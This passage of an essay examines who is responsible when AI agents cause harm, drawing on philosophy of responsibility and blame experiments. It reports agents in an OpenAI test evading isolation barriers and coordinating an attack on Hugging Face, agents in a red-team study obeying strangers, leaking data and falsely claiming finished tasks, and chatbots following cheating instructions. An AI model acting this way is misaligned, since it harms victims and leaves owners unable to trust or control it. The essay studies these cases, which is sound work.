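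The objection fits a bare model better than an AI agent, which can have a memory and goals that last from one run to the next. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also doubt that a bare language model could ever be a person, but they leave open the possibility that a larger system designed around one could be.

A more stubborn problem is that people can easily alter a machine. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* points out that people can upgrade a digital system, attack it, or instruct it to change its characteristics. Company B could give its agents new priorities the morning after the deaths. Blaming them would then be rather like blaming a replacement driver for the previous driver's crash. People also change, but usually slowly, and they can remember what they were like before.

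The strongest objection to blaming machines is that their owners can rewrite their character. It is the strongest because it doesn't depend on settling what consciousness is. Engineers could make a machine easier to blame by preventing its owners from rewriting its character. But this would also make the machine more dangerous because nobody could correct it, so no sensible city would buy an ambulance system built that way.

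### Could a machine be responsible like a company?

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compares machines with companies. He defines an intentional agent as something with beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on both. For example, someone who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. Economists use beliefs and goals to explain the behaviour of firms, and engineers explain robots in much the same way. List thinks that if we can't make sense of something's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe it is one. Many philosophers accept that some companies are themselves responsible for what they do, and List sees no reason in principle to exclude machines.

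List argues that to be responsible, a machine would need to be able to judge what is right and wrong and respond to that judgement, have access to the information it needs, and control its choice. He doesn't infer that a machine is responsible just because blaming it would fill a gap in responsibility, since nobody holds a hurricane responsible for damage that no person caused. A well-organised company can meet these conditions through its procedures, such as an ethics committee. Outsiders can then challenge its conduct with reasons and get reasons back, which makes it what Pettit calls "conversable". List requires a machine to grasp reasons and answer with them, but not to feel anything.

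A company can do this because it has people in it, some of whom may be ashamed of what it did. List replies that a machine could come to respond to reasons through some other mechanism. This seems right about reasons, but it doesn't address shame.

List acknowledged that existing AI did not meet his conditions, so he proposed that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or somebody else takes full responsibility. The owner or operator could accept strict liability, as food companies do. Otherwise, List warned, companies could hand their riskiest decisions to these systems and then say that "the algorithm did it".

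*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that List's proposal would make someone pay in full for harm when, by List's own reasoning, they are not fully responsible for it. Company directors agreed to a role that carries such duties, but it is not obvious who has a similar role for a machine that keeps changing after it is sold. Requiring machines to be moral could also delay software that diagnoses patients better than doctors do. The paper favours no-fault insurance for medical AI, which would compensate patients without finding anyone liable.

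The complaint that charging the operator is unfair would be serious if liability implied guilt. But if liability is a known cost of running a profitable system, charging the operator seems fairer than leaving the patient with the loss. Insurance would also protect the patient, but careless operators would have less reason to improve if every operator paid the same premium.

### Duties without a mind

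In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto propose to stop asking what a machine really is and to treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. A society could then make a machine pay for the damage it does without giving it a vote or deciding whether it has a mind.

Their precedent is maritime law. When a shipowner is abroad or hides behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim, and nobody has to believe the ship is conscious. They imagine a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner has died. If it caused harm, the victims would have no owner to sue, but a court could seize the program's money or shut it down.

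A sanction works only if the machine has something to lose. Leibo and colleagues suggest taking its money, computing power, access to networks, or the registration that allows it to do business. They expect such sanctions to deter other agents, satisfy people's need for justice, remove faulty machines from use and reform the rest. Removal and reform are plausible, but a city can already withdraw or repair a faulty lift without making it a legal person. Deterrence requires a machine that plans ahead and has goals that the loss would hinder. A fine would not deter a ranking model that has no account and no plans. As for justice, a court's judgement against a program may comfort some victims, but it would be strange to say that the program had suffered for what it did.

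A machine could also escape responsibility by copying itself and returning under a new identity, much as the owners of an indebted company sometimes close it and open another. Leibo and colleagues therefore want any registration scheme to record which agents created which.

The machine would need a source of money to pay its debts. Leibo and colleagues borrow an idea from Roman law, under which a slave owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to trade with. The owner's liability was limited to the fund. Machines could similarly have registered capital or insurance. But the cap on liability that attracted Roman owners would also attract modern ones. Suppose company B had set aside £2 million to cover its dispatch agents' debts and owed nothing beyond that. The forty families would get £50,000 each, and company B could keep the rest of its profits.

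Owners could therefore use a machine's legal personality to avoid responsibility. When a European Parliament report in 2017 suggested exploring the status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, critics said that manufacturers were trying to absolve themselves. List answers that such a status need not excuse the people behind a machine, just as a company's legal personality does not excuse its directors. Whether it would excuse them depends on how legislators write the rules and courts apply them, although a Canadian tribunal did reject an airline's attempt to treat its chatbot as responsible for what the chatbot said.

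Leibo and colleagues are right that requiring every machine to have a responsible owner won't help when the owner dies or can't be found. In those cases, a machine with its own fund is better than nothing. When there is an owner, money from the fund should be in addition to what the owner owes.

### Blaming the dispatch system

In the heatwave case, companies A and B and the city are all easy to find. If the inquiry blamed the dispatch system, the city could switch off the agents, and company B could change how the agents count available ambulances. If the law had required a fund, the families might get some money without waiting years for a court to decide who was at fault. None of these benefits depends on whether the system deserves blame.

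The families would still have nobody who understood what had happened to them. The agents could give an accurate account of every trade and apologise if asked. But unless they could grasp why the deaths mattered, the apology would only be more output from the software that left the district without ambulances. Some families might blame the system anyway, as people in experiments sometimes do, and this could suit the officials who bought it. An inquiry that stopped at the software would not examine why those officials let it lend out ambulances during a heatwave or gave one supervisor so little time for each call.

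## Who is responsible when many machine agents cause harm together?

A government can do serious harm without any one official having done much. One official drafts a policy, another checks the cost, a minister signs it and a hundred people carry it out. Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. He thought that blaming either whoever is in charge or everybody together distorts the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person had caused and chosen. Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. Teams write software, other teams build on it, and customers set it up in their own way, so an error that hurts someone may not be any one person's doing.

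In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues that investigators often give up on individuals too early. After an oil spill, they may find nobody who caused "the environmental harm" but easily find who skipped the usual safety precautions at the well. He accepts, though, that once they have blamed everyone who deserves it, the damage may still be far greater than those people's mistakes seem to account for.

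That shortfall is a responsibility gap under the mismatch definition. But Da Silva warns that responsibility gaps and the problem of many hands do not always occur together. Three people are enough to produce a gap, and writers who describe climate change as a problem of many hands are often asking who has to act now rather than who is to blame.

### When the hands are machines

Each of Thompson's officials could deserve a little blame, but it makes little sense to blame software. So when software does most of the work, people who could deserve blame cause less of the harm. Machines also work together differently from officials.

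A company can run thousands of copies of one model. A thousand clerks make different mistakes, many of which cancel out, but copies tend to make the same mistake in the same circumstances. This can make the harm much larger but also easier to explain, because one decision by a few developers may have caused all of it.

Machines are also fast. A human dispatcher who hears that three colleagues have just lent out ambulances can hesitate before lending a fourth, but Company B's agents could finish the whole series of trades before anyone had read about the first. Agents can pass tasks to other agents, which may divide them up and pass them on again, so the person who gave the original instruction may not know how many agents worked on it.

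The agents may also belong to different organisations. When one service's agents deal with another's in a market, nobody has authority over all of them, whereas a minister has some authority over everyone in her ministry, however large it is.

Writing about distributed responsibility in 2016, Luciano Floridi argued that people and programs in such networks can together do something bad through steps that are neither good nor bad in themselves. This description fits the ambulance trades. Drawing partly on strict liability, he proposed treating every party that helped to cause the result as fully responsible, whatever it intended, unless there is a reason to exempt it.

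The default gives everyone a reason to monitor the whole network, but it initially holds everyone equally responsible, whatever their part in the harm. A neighbouring service that borrowed one ambulance with permission would start out just as responsible for the forty deaths as company B. Floridi allows exemptions, but to decide who deserves one, an inquiry would need much the same investigation of causes and choices that Thompson recommended.

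### A committee that does what none of its members want

A group can go wrong even if it is small, slow and entirely human. In Philip Pettit's best-known example, which Da Silva discusses, a committee of three at an employee-owned firm must decide whether to cut pay to buy a new safety measure. The firm will make the cut only if a majority says yes to each of three questions. The members vote as follows.

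| Member | Is the danger serious? | Would the measure work? | Is the loss of pay bearable? | Does this member favour the cut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Votes in favour** | **2 of 3** | **2 of 3** | **2 of 3** | **0 of 3** |

Each question passes by two votes to one, so the firm cuts everyone's pay, although all three members think it should not. If an employee complains, each member can truthfully say they were against the cut.

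Pettit would hold the firm itself responsible. In his view, if we excused the members and could not blame the group, people could use groups to do harm that nobody would have to answer for. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, he argues that corporations are "conversable" because they can exchange reasons with outsiders, and that we can properly hold conversable agents responsible for what they do. He concludes that we can properly hold corporations responsible.

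Thompson is less interested in whether a company is a moral agent. A court can fine it and the public can condemn it even if it isn't one. If it is, the people inside it will still feel the effects of the fine, and some of them will have to respond. He doesn't object to blaming the organisation, but he does object to blaming it alone, because that treats its most careless and most careful members alike.

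The members' excuse may also be weaker than it sounds. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) called Thompson and Pettit's conclusions "too quick". They later pointed out in *Voids or Fragmentation* that the committee members could have voted strategically. If A had said the danger was not serious, that question would have failed and so would the pay cut. B and C could have stopped it in the same way. The members have an excuse only if it would have been wrong to vote against their honest opinion on one question to get the right result overall.

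It seems harsh to blame A for saying what she thought about the danger, but she knew the rule for combining the answers and could have told her colleagues what decision it was leading to. It is hard to expect the same of software. Suppose the ambulance service used three models to decide whether to lend a vehicle, and asked each whether the vehicle was idle, whether the neighbouring service needed it more and whether it would be back in time. Each model might find a different reason to advise against the loan, while the program that counted the answers question by question found a majority in favour on each and approved it. It would then make sense to ask who chose this way of counting, since a vote on the loan itself would have stopped it.

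### Gaps or fragments

Braham and van Hees prove that, on a fairly ordinary account of responsibility, no procedure can avoid these difficulties altogether unless one person makes all the decisions.

On their account, someone is responsible for a feature of an outcome if she is a competent agent, helped to cause that feature and could have done something less likely to help cause it. They count an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that together were sufficient for the result. A vote for the winning side can therefore count as a cause even when that side had votes to spare.

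They then ask three things of a procedure.

- **No dictator:** no single person can force any outcome she likes, whatever the others do.
- **No gaps:** for every feature of every outcome, at least one person is responsible.
- **No fragmentation:** everybody who is responsible for some feature of an outcome is responsible for the same features.

No procedure has all three properties. If it has no gaps and no fragmentation, it has a dictator.

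Fragmentation is the least familiar of these ideas. Suppose a university department is choosing between Alice, a female theorist, Ben, a male theorist, and Charlie, a male statistician. The committee's votes produce a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice could have voted for Charlie, so she is responsible for the department hiring another theorist, but not for it hiring another man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the department hiring another man, but not for it hiring another theorist. Only the chair is responsible for everything about the appointment.

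Responsibility gaps can arise in equally ordinary situations. Two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Each is responsible for where she went, but neither is responsible for their failure to meet, because neither had a choice that would have made it less likely.

When friends miss each other, the failure of coordination is only a nuisance, but Braham and van Hees note that such failures can also be serious. They cite a case of sharecropping in India that an economist has identified as a source of poverty. Dispatch agents that sent two ambulances to one street and none to the next would fail in the same way as the friends.

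The theorem shows that any procedure without a dictator must produce a gap or a fragment in some possible case, but that case may be rare. It also covers responsibility for almost any feature of an outcome, although most people would not care whether anyone was responsible for hiring a man with glasses. The proof is only about individuals, so Pettit could accept it and still fill the gap by blaming the group.

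Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmented responsibility than gaps in it, because fragments at least leave somebody responsible for each part of the harm. But fragmentation makes it hard to compare how responsible people are. To decide how much the member who voted for Charlie should answer for, one has to decide how much it matters that the department hired a man, and anyone who wants to avoid blame can dispute that.

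The proof assumes that everyone who takes part is capable of being responsible. Replacing people with machines can therefore leave a gap where responsibility would otherwise only have been fragmented. If a program had broken the tie, the other two members would still have been responsible for the theorist and the man, but nobody on the committee would have been responsible for the choice of Ben in particular. Anyone responsible for that choice would be outside the committee, perhaps whoever gave the program the casting vote.

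### Taking turns

Changing the order in which the parties act can sometimes help. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a party is responsible for a harm only if it could have prevented the harm whatever the others did.

Their main example is a river in which 15 kg of a pollutant will kill the fish. Two factories, A and B, hold 20 kg each. If both dump their waste at the same time, neither is responsible on this definition, because neither could have saved the fish alone. Now suppose A decides first and B knows what A did. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible. But if A dumps, the fish will die whatever B does, and A can say that B might have killed them anyway.

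Jiang and Naumov argue that A is responsible for the fact that nobody can be held responsible. If A had held back, either the fish would have lived or B would have been to blame. They call this second-order responsibility. A more familiar example is a scientific conference where the chair assigns each paper to a reviewer. A reviewer who does nothing is responsible for the missing review, but if the chair never assigned one, the chair is responsible for the fact that no reviewer can be blamed.

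Repeating the step gives higher orders of responsibility. If three factories hold 20 kg each and act in turn, the first may be responsible only at the third order. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* parties each act once, in turn, and the harm occurs, at least one of them is responsible at order *n* or lower.

The result is reassuring for factories but less so for ambulance dispatch, where agents act many times, often at the same moment, and without knowing everything the others have done. An earlier result by another researcher covers parties that act repeatedly, but there the order of responsibility can rise almost to the number of ways events could unfold. Knowing that somebody was responsible at the ten-thousandth order would not mean much to grieving families.

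A fixed order does not always close a first-order gap either. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, give the example of American states in which a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. The board decides first. If it refuses and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, the governor could not have saved him, and the board can say that the governor might have refused too. If the governor decided first, the same problem would arise with the roles reversed. On the definition in their other paper, though, the board has second-order responsibility, because its approval would have left the decision to the governor alone.

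The same paper also shows that many procedures without a dictator always leave exactly one party responsible when harm occurs, but these procedures are hard to recognise. Even if each party acts only once and in a fixed order, computer scientists know no efficient method for checking whether a procedure has this property. A city could check a system with five agents by going through every combination of their choices, but if each agent has two options, every further agent doubles the number of combinations.

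Another problem is that the definition identifies who had the power to prevent a harm, which is useful to know but doesn't establish who was at fault. The paper describes how one author's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so its driver could not have prevented the crash at that point, but the uncle could have by driving on. Under the definition, he is therefore responsible and the lorry driver is not. Most people would want to know why the lorry was so close before deciding who was at fault.

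### Does blame shrink as the numbers grow?

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a less strict test in 2004, which gives each party a score between 0 and 1. The score is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would have made that party's action decisive.

If a committee votes 6–5 for a motion, each of the six votes in favour is decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of those voters scores 1. If it votes 11–0, five others would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. Each member of Pettit's committee scores 1, because any of them could have stopped the pay cut by changing a single answer.

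If 700 agents attack a computer system and any 100 of them would have been enough, each agent scores 1/601, because 600 others would have to drop out for it to be decisive. Each would have scored 1 if only the necessary 100 had taken part. The extra attackers therefore reduce every agent's score to almost nothing, even though the attack is no better.

These scores are not shares of the blame, since they add up to 6 in the close vote and to less than 2 in the unanimous one. Chockler and Halpern defined blame separately and made it depend on what a person believed when she acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet scores 1 for responsibility and the others score 0, while each of the ten scores 1/10 for blame.

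It seems doubtful that blame should shrink in this way. If eleven jurors convicted a man they all knew to be innocent, it would be very strange to think each of them six times less guilty than if the vote had been close. Thompson rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" because everyone involved can use it by pointing to the others, which would leave nobody responsible for something they all did. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. Kiener would agree, since he holds Carol and Dan each answerable for the whole crash.

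The number of people involved can still affect blame indirectly. A juror who believed her vote would change nothing may deserve less blame than one who knew it would send the defendant to prison. The number may also matter when people divide the cost of repairs. But the score mainly measures how much difference a party made, and someone can behave very badly without making much difference.

The measure is more informative about operators. If one company launched all 700 agents and could have chosen not to, it scores 1 because the attack depended on its decision. Running more copies lowers each agent's score but not the company's. If seventy companies had launched ten agents each, any ten companies would have been enough for the attack, and each company would score 1/61. No company could have prevented the attack alone, so under Jiang and Naumov's definition, none would be responsible for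 it if they had all acted at once.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An attack on roughly this scale took place in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how the agents divided up the work. OpenAI did not pay METR for the investigation, but it gave METR free credits for using its models and had the right to remove confidential information from the text.

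OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which ran on several different models and were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 later took part in the attack.

The work had something like a management structure. METR estimates that one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Nine of 30 runs that METR picked at random had received work traceable to that agent. Together, the agents reached results that none of them could have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk.

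If 700 people had done this, the police would mainly want the organiser, but they would also have a case against the people who followed her orders. Neither the agent that organised this nor the agents that helped it can plausibly be blamed. It wasn't hard to identify who had launched them, though, because they all belonged to one company. METR does not say how few agents would have been enough, but the number would matter only for the agents' scores.

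Once the company has been identified, people still have to decide how much blame it deserves and who within it deserves some. Like Lauwaert and Oimann, Thompson thinks an executive can be blamed if they should have expected the kind of mistake that occurred. On this view, OpenAI's staff could be to blame even if they did not foresee this attack, or that one agent would organise hundreds of others. It matters more whether they should have expected agents to get around the barriers that kept them apart, and what they did to check those barriers. An inquiry might find only a few ordinary oversights, none of which seems serious enough to justify all the blame for an attack by 700 agents. People who accept Pettit's argument could then blame OpenAI itself for the rest.

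### Agents with different owners

Responsibility is less clear when the agents answer to different people. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six AI agents with email accounts, a shared chat service, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual computers. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and could change its permissions. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

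The agents sometimes followed instructions from people who did not own them, and they disclosed sensitive information. Some were vulnerable to people pretending to be the owner. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not, so an owner who asked her agent about its work could get a false answer.

These were deliberate attempts to cause trouble, and people started most of what the agents did. Shapira and colleagues therefore show that such failures can happen, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

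Even a short chain of such failures could involve several people. Suppose a stranger talks one person's agent into an unsafe way of handling files, a second person's agent learns it from the first, and a third person loses her work as a result. Most of the blame is the stranger's if he meant harm, but it is harder to know whom to blame if he only made a careless suggestion. The first owner let strangers give her agent instructions, the second let his agent learn from other agents, and the company that supplied the underlying model had trained it to be helpful to almost anyone. Each of them is responsible for something, but perhaps nobody is responsible for how their choices combined. The agents in the study could also rewrite the files containing their own instructions, so by the time of the harm an owner might not recognise the instructions her agent was following.

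The ambulance trades have the same structure. The neighbouring services' agents asked for vehicles because their own areas were short, as their owners wanted. Company B's agents agreed because the rules allowed it. B might have saved the forty people who died in the district by setting a higher minimum there on its own. If so, the number of other parties involved does not excuse B. But suppose every service in the region was short, and safe cover depended on all of them holding some vehicles back. Then each service could truthfully say that it could not have kept the whole region safe on its own.

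Thompson suggests looking for the people who designed such an arrangement, or who could have changed it and did not. He expects the problem of many hands to recur here, since organisations take shape over years and some of the designers will have left. He therefore proposes appointing particular people to oversee the structure from now on, with the authority to change it or at least to recommend changes, though he admits the irony of addressing a problem of many hands by adding more. These overseers need to be independent of the organisations they oversee and also know them well. He acknowledges that these requirements conflict, because the people who know most are usually insiders.

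In the heatwave case, the city and the neighbouring services each watched their own ambulances. If nobody had the job of watching the trade between services, an inquiry could find that every service had kept to its own rules. It could still ask why the services connected their agents without giving anyone that job.

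## Do people feel less responsible when a machine makes the moral judgement?

The supervisor who approved the rankings in the heatwave case might deserve some blame for the deaths without feeling any. Her feelings matter in practice because someone who feels responsible for a decision has a reason to check it beforehand and own up to it afterwards. Other people's opinions matter too, since colleagues, journalists and juries help decide who has to answer for a harm. She might feel innocent while everyone else blames her, or the other way round, so the experiments on each are best considered separately.

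### How people feel about their own part

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether people feel less responsible when software narrows their choices. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short videos in which the drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather. After each video, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. One group could choose any of the six. For the other groups, an AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one to choose from.

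In the first nine rounds, the system always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everybody experienced at least one. Participants then rated their responsibility on a seven-point scale. Those with a single action felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. People with two, four and six actions did not detectably differ.

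Designers could apparently remove most of the bad options without making people feel like bystanders, but people with two actions made no better decisions than people with six. Only people with a single action did better, so the design that protected the drone also left people feeling least responsible for it.

Participants' sense of responsibility also did not match how much control they had. Nobody could have saved the drone in the last round, yet participants with six actions felt more responsible for the crash than those with one. They may have been reacting to having a choice, even one that could not help. Faas and colleagues warn that this might tempt designers to offer "pseudo-choices". A supervisor given a second button that does nothing might feel responsible, and look responsible to an inquiry, without being able to prevent harm.

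The participants weren't experts, and no real drone crashed. It is also unclear whether participants given only one action shifted responsibility onto the AI. The paper's abstract reports no change in how responsible participants considered the AI, but the detailed results show a difference between the groups with one and six actions. A bigger limitation is that the experiment had no comparison group with a human helper. Someone whose boss had crossed out five of six options might feel just as detached, which would mean the detachment comes from the lack of choice rather than from the machine.

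In an earlier experiment, Leib and other colleagues found in 2024 that people making ethical decisions felt they shared responsibility with an AI adviser to the same extent as with a human one, according to *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025). So people may shed some responsibility onto any adviser, and may do so no more easily with a machine than with a person.

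### Cheating through a machine

People's behaviour may reveal something they wouldn't admit in a questionnaire. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues gave people a small reward for lying. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one US cent for every point they reported, up to 60 cents. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or told a simple program how to report them.

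| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A program following rules | Specified what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples | About 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

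A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half of those who could delegate did so, and their honesty rates were much the same.

Köbis and colleagues suggest that people avoid lying partly because they don't want to think of themselves as liars. Someone who writes a rule to report every die roll of one as a six has plainly ordered a lie, but turning a dial towards profit lets the program work out how to cheat without a specific order. This doesn't fully explain the results, since even people who wrote explicit rules were less honest than people who did their own reporting, which surprised the researchers.

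The figure for the dial probably overstates how dishonest people were. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so a participant who set it one notch away was classed as a partial cheat. However, the main results held when the researchers measured how much people inflated their rolls instead of classifying participants as honest or dishonest.

When two further studies compared machines with human helpers, people asked the machines for only slightly more cheating, if any. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a chatbot. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked the chatbot for more. The fourth study used a tax that went to the Red Cross. Its 695 participants wanted the human agent to declare 85.0%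 of their income on average, and the machine 82.9%. That difference is tiny beside the effect of the dial, but it could add up across a whole country.

The opportunity to be vague therefore seems to matter more than the machine. Human organisations offer it too, as when a manager sets a sales target and makes clear that she doesn't want to hear how her staff meet it. But the researchers did not give anyone a dial for instructing a human agent, so they could not directly compare human and machine agents instructed in this way.

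People and machines differed far more in how they responded to dishonest instructions. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The chatbots carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures may not hold for newer ones. Ending each instruction with an explicit ban was the most effective way to stop the chatbots from cheating. A human subordinate who refuses an order can prevent harm, and one who obeys may feel guilty and later tell someone. When software replaces the subordinate, the person giving the order may be the only one left who could feel guilty.

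This evidence is mainly about how people behaved. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, but found no clear way to interpret the answers. People who used the dial may have cheated because they felt less responsible, or they may equally have felt fully responsible and decided that nobody would mind about a few cents.

### Whom people blame

Several experiments found that observers held people more responsible for a mistake when those people worked with a machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. The team was either two employees or an employee and an AI system,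 and the story did not reveal which member had made the mistake. Participants then used a slider to divide responsibility between the two members, with 100 assigning all of it to the employee being judged.

In one study, 602 observers gave the employee about 65 points when the teammate was an AI system and 51 when it was another employee. The scores were 65 and 54 when the mistake was only a mix-up of file numbers that made another team work overtime.

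In two other studies, people imagined being the employee. They gave themselves 48 points with an AI teammate and 41 with a human one in the first study, and 59 and 48 in the second. The last study compared the two perspectives. People judging an employee called Jo gave Jo 64 points with an AI teammate and 55 with a human one, while people imagining themselves in Jo's place gave themselves 56 and 45. People gave themselves fewer points than they gave Jo, but the AI teammate raised the score in both cases. These self-ratings are weak evidence of how responsible people feel, because the participants had not approved any loans and were guessing how they would judge themselves if they had.

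Nyilasy and colleagues think people look to the human for the decision because they regard an AI system as less free to decide for itself. In the study with observers, ratings of each team member's autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the difference. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, which leaves more room for choices that happen to favour a theory.

Another difficulty is that the slider divided all responsibility between the AI and the employee. Participants who found it silly to blame software would have had to blame the employee more, even if they didn't think she had done anything worse. The scores may therefore reflect reluctance to blame machines. Participants also had no way to blame the bank or the company that sold it the system, though many might have held these most responsible.

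People may also judge differently when blaming someone costs them money. In the experiment by Leib and colleagues, 60 people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some had read advice, from another person or from the AI model GPT-4, that urged them to be selfish or to share. A separate group of 633 Americans then evaluated their choices. Each evaluator could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish a decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. A hundred points were worth £4, and the evaluators knew that the researchers would carry out the decisions of one evaluator in ten.

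Evaluators spent an average of 5.4 points on punishing people who had been selfish without any advice. They spent 4.3 if the person had followed selfish advice, whether it came from a human or the AI. If the person had ignored advice to share, they spent 6.2 points when the adviser was human and 6.0 when it was the AI, a difference too small to be reliable. Evaluators therefore punished people slightly less for following bad advice, but no less when the advice came from a machine than from a human.

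The evaluators also used a slider to divide responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser. When someone had followed selfish advice, they held an AI adviser slightly less responsible than a human one, giving the AI about 36 points out of 100 and the human about 38. Leib and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. The slider again forced people to take responsibility from one party to give it to the other. Evaluators could punish only the decision-maker, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they wanted to fine the adviser or the company behind it.

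The equal punishments are mildly reassuring because they suggest that "the AI told me to" works no better as an excuse than "my friend told me to". Some managers may already suspect this. Leib and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred advice from people to advice from algorithms.

### When the machine chooses how to do it

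Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used stories in which a user gives an AI system an instruction and the system steals money by hacking into bank accounts. Participants rated each party on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame everyone heavily or nobody at all.

The second of their five studies, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. When the user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts, participants gave the user 87 for blame and the AI 47. When the user only told it to make money and it chose hacking by itself, the user got 50 and the AI 74. In a third version, the AI decided to get rich without being asked, as a way to gain influence, and the scores barely changed, to 49 and 73. Participants apparently cared little about who had chosen the goal once the AI had chosen the crime.

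In the die game, people cheated most when they gave the program only a goal, and observers of the hacking story were much easier on a user who had done the same. Anyone who wants a machine to do something dishonest therefore has two reasons to keep the instructions vague. The two cases differ, though, because the user in the hacking story had an innocent aim, while many of the people who turned the dial must have guessed what would follow. Observers would probably be harsher on a user they suspected of hoping for a crime.

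In the third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. The table compares how much participants blamed an AI and a person in the same role.

| Part played in the theft | Blame for an AI | Blame for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack accounts | 57 | 87 |
| Hacked accounts on instruction | 47 | 87 |
| Told the other only to make money | 26 | 50 |
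| Was told only to make money, and chose to hack | 74 | 94 |

People blamed the person more than the AI in every row. This supports the idea that observers are reluctant to blame machines, and here a slider could not have produced the result. But 74 out of 100 is a lot of blame for something that most philosophers don't consider a moral agent. If juries also tend to blame the AI, a company might benefit from arguing that the AI chose to commit the crime on its own.

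Mentioning more parties may also reduce how much people blame the user. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had ignored or skipped safety tests, participants saw the developer as a major cause of the theft. Their ratings of the user fell, especially if the AI had chosen the method, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. In the last study, the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had still asked only for money.

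That drop is striking because participants could blame the components more without blaming the user less. It should be treated with some caution, though, because the comparison is between people recruited for different studies, whose average ages were about 38 and 45. If the drop is real, the way an investigator describes a system could change how guilty its user looks. An inquiry into the heatwave deaths would have to describe at least two systems, the ranking model and the dispatch agents. All these judgements also come from people in the United Kingdom and the United States who read about an invented theft, while a real jury would hear both sides before deciding.

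### Why the results differ

The loan studies and the hacking studies gave participants different information, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on whether people blame the human or the machine. Participants in the loan studies weren't told who had made the mistake, and they leaned towards blaming the human. In the hacking studies, participants who were told that the AI had chosen to commit a crime blamed the AI more than the user. When the user had ordered the crime, they blamed the user more. In both sets of studies, people seem to have blamed whoever they thought had made the harmful choice, and to have assumed it was the human if they weren't told.

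The person's job also matters. A loan officer is supposed to judge applications, so a bad decision suggests that she neglected her work even if a machine helped her. The user in the hacking story had no duty beyond giving a sensible instruction. People overseeing the drone had a duty, but those who could take only one action could do little to fulfil it, which may be why they felt less responsible.

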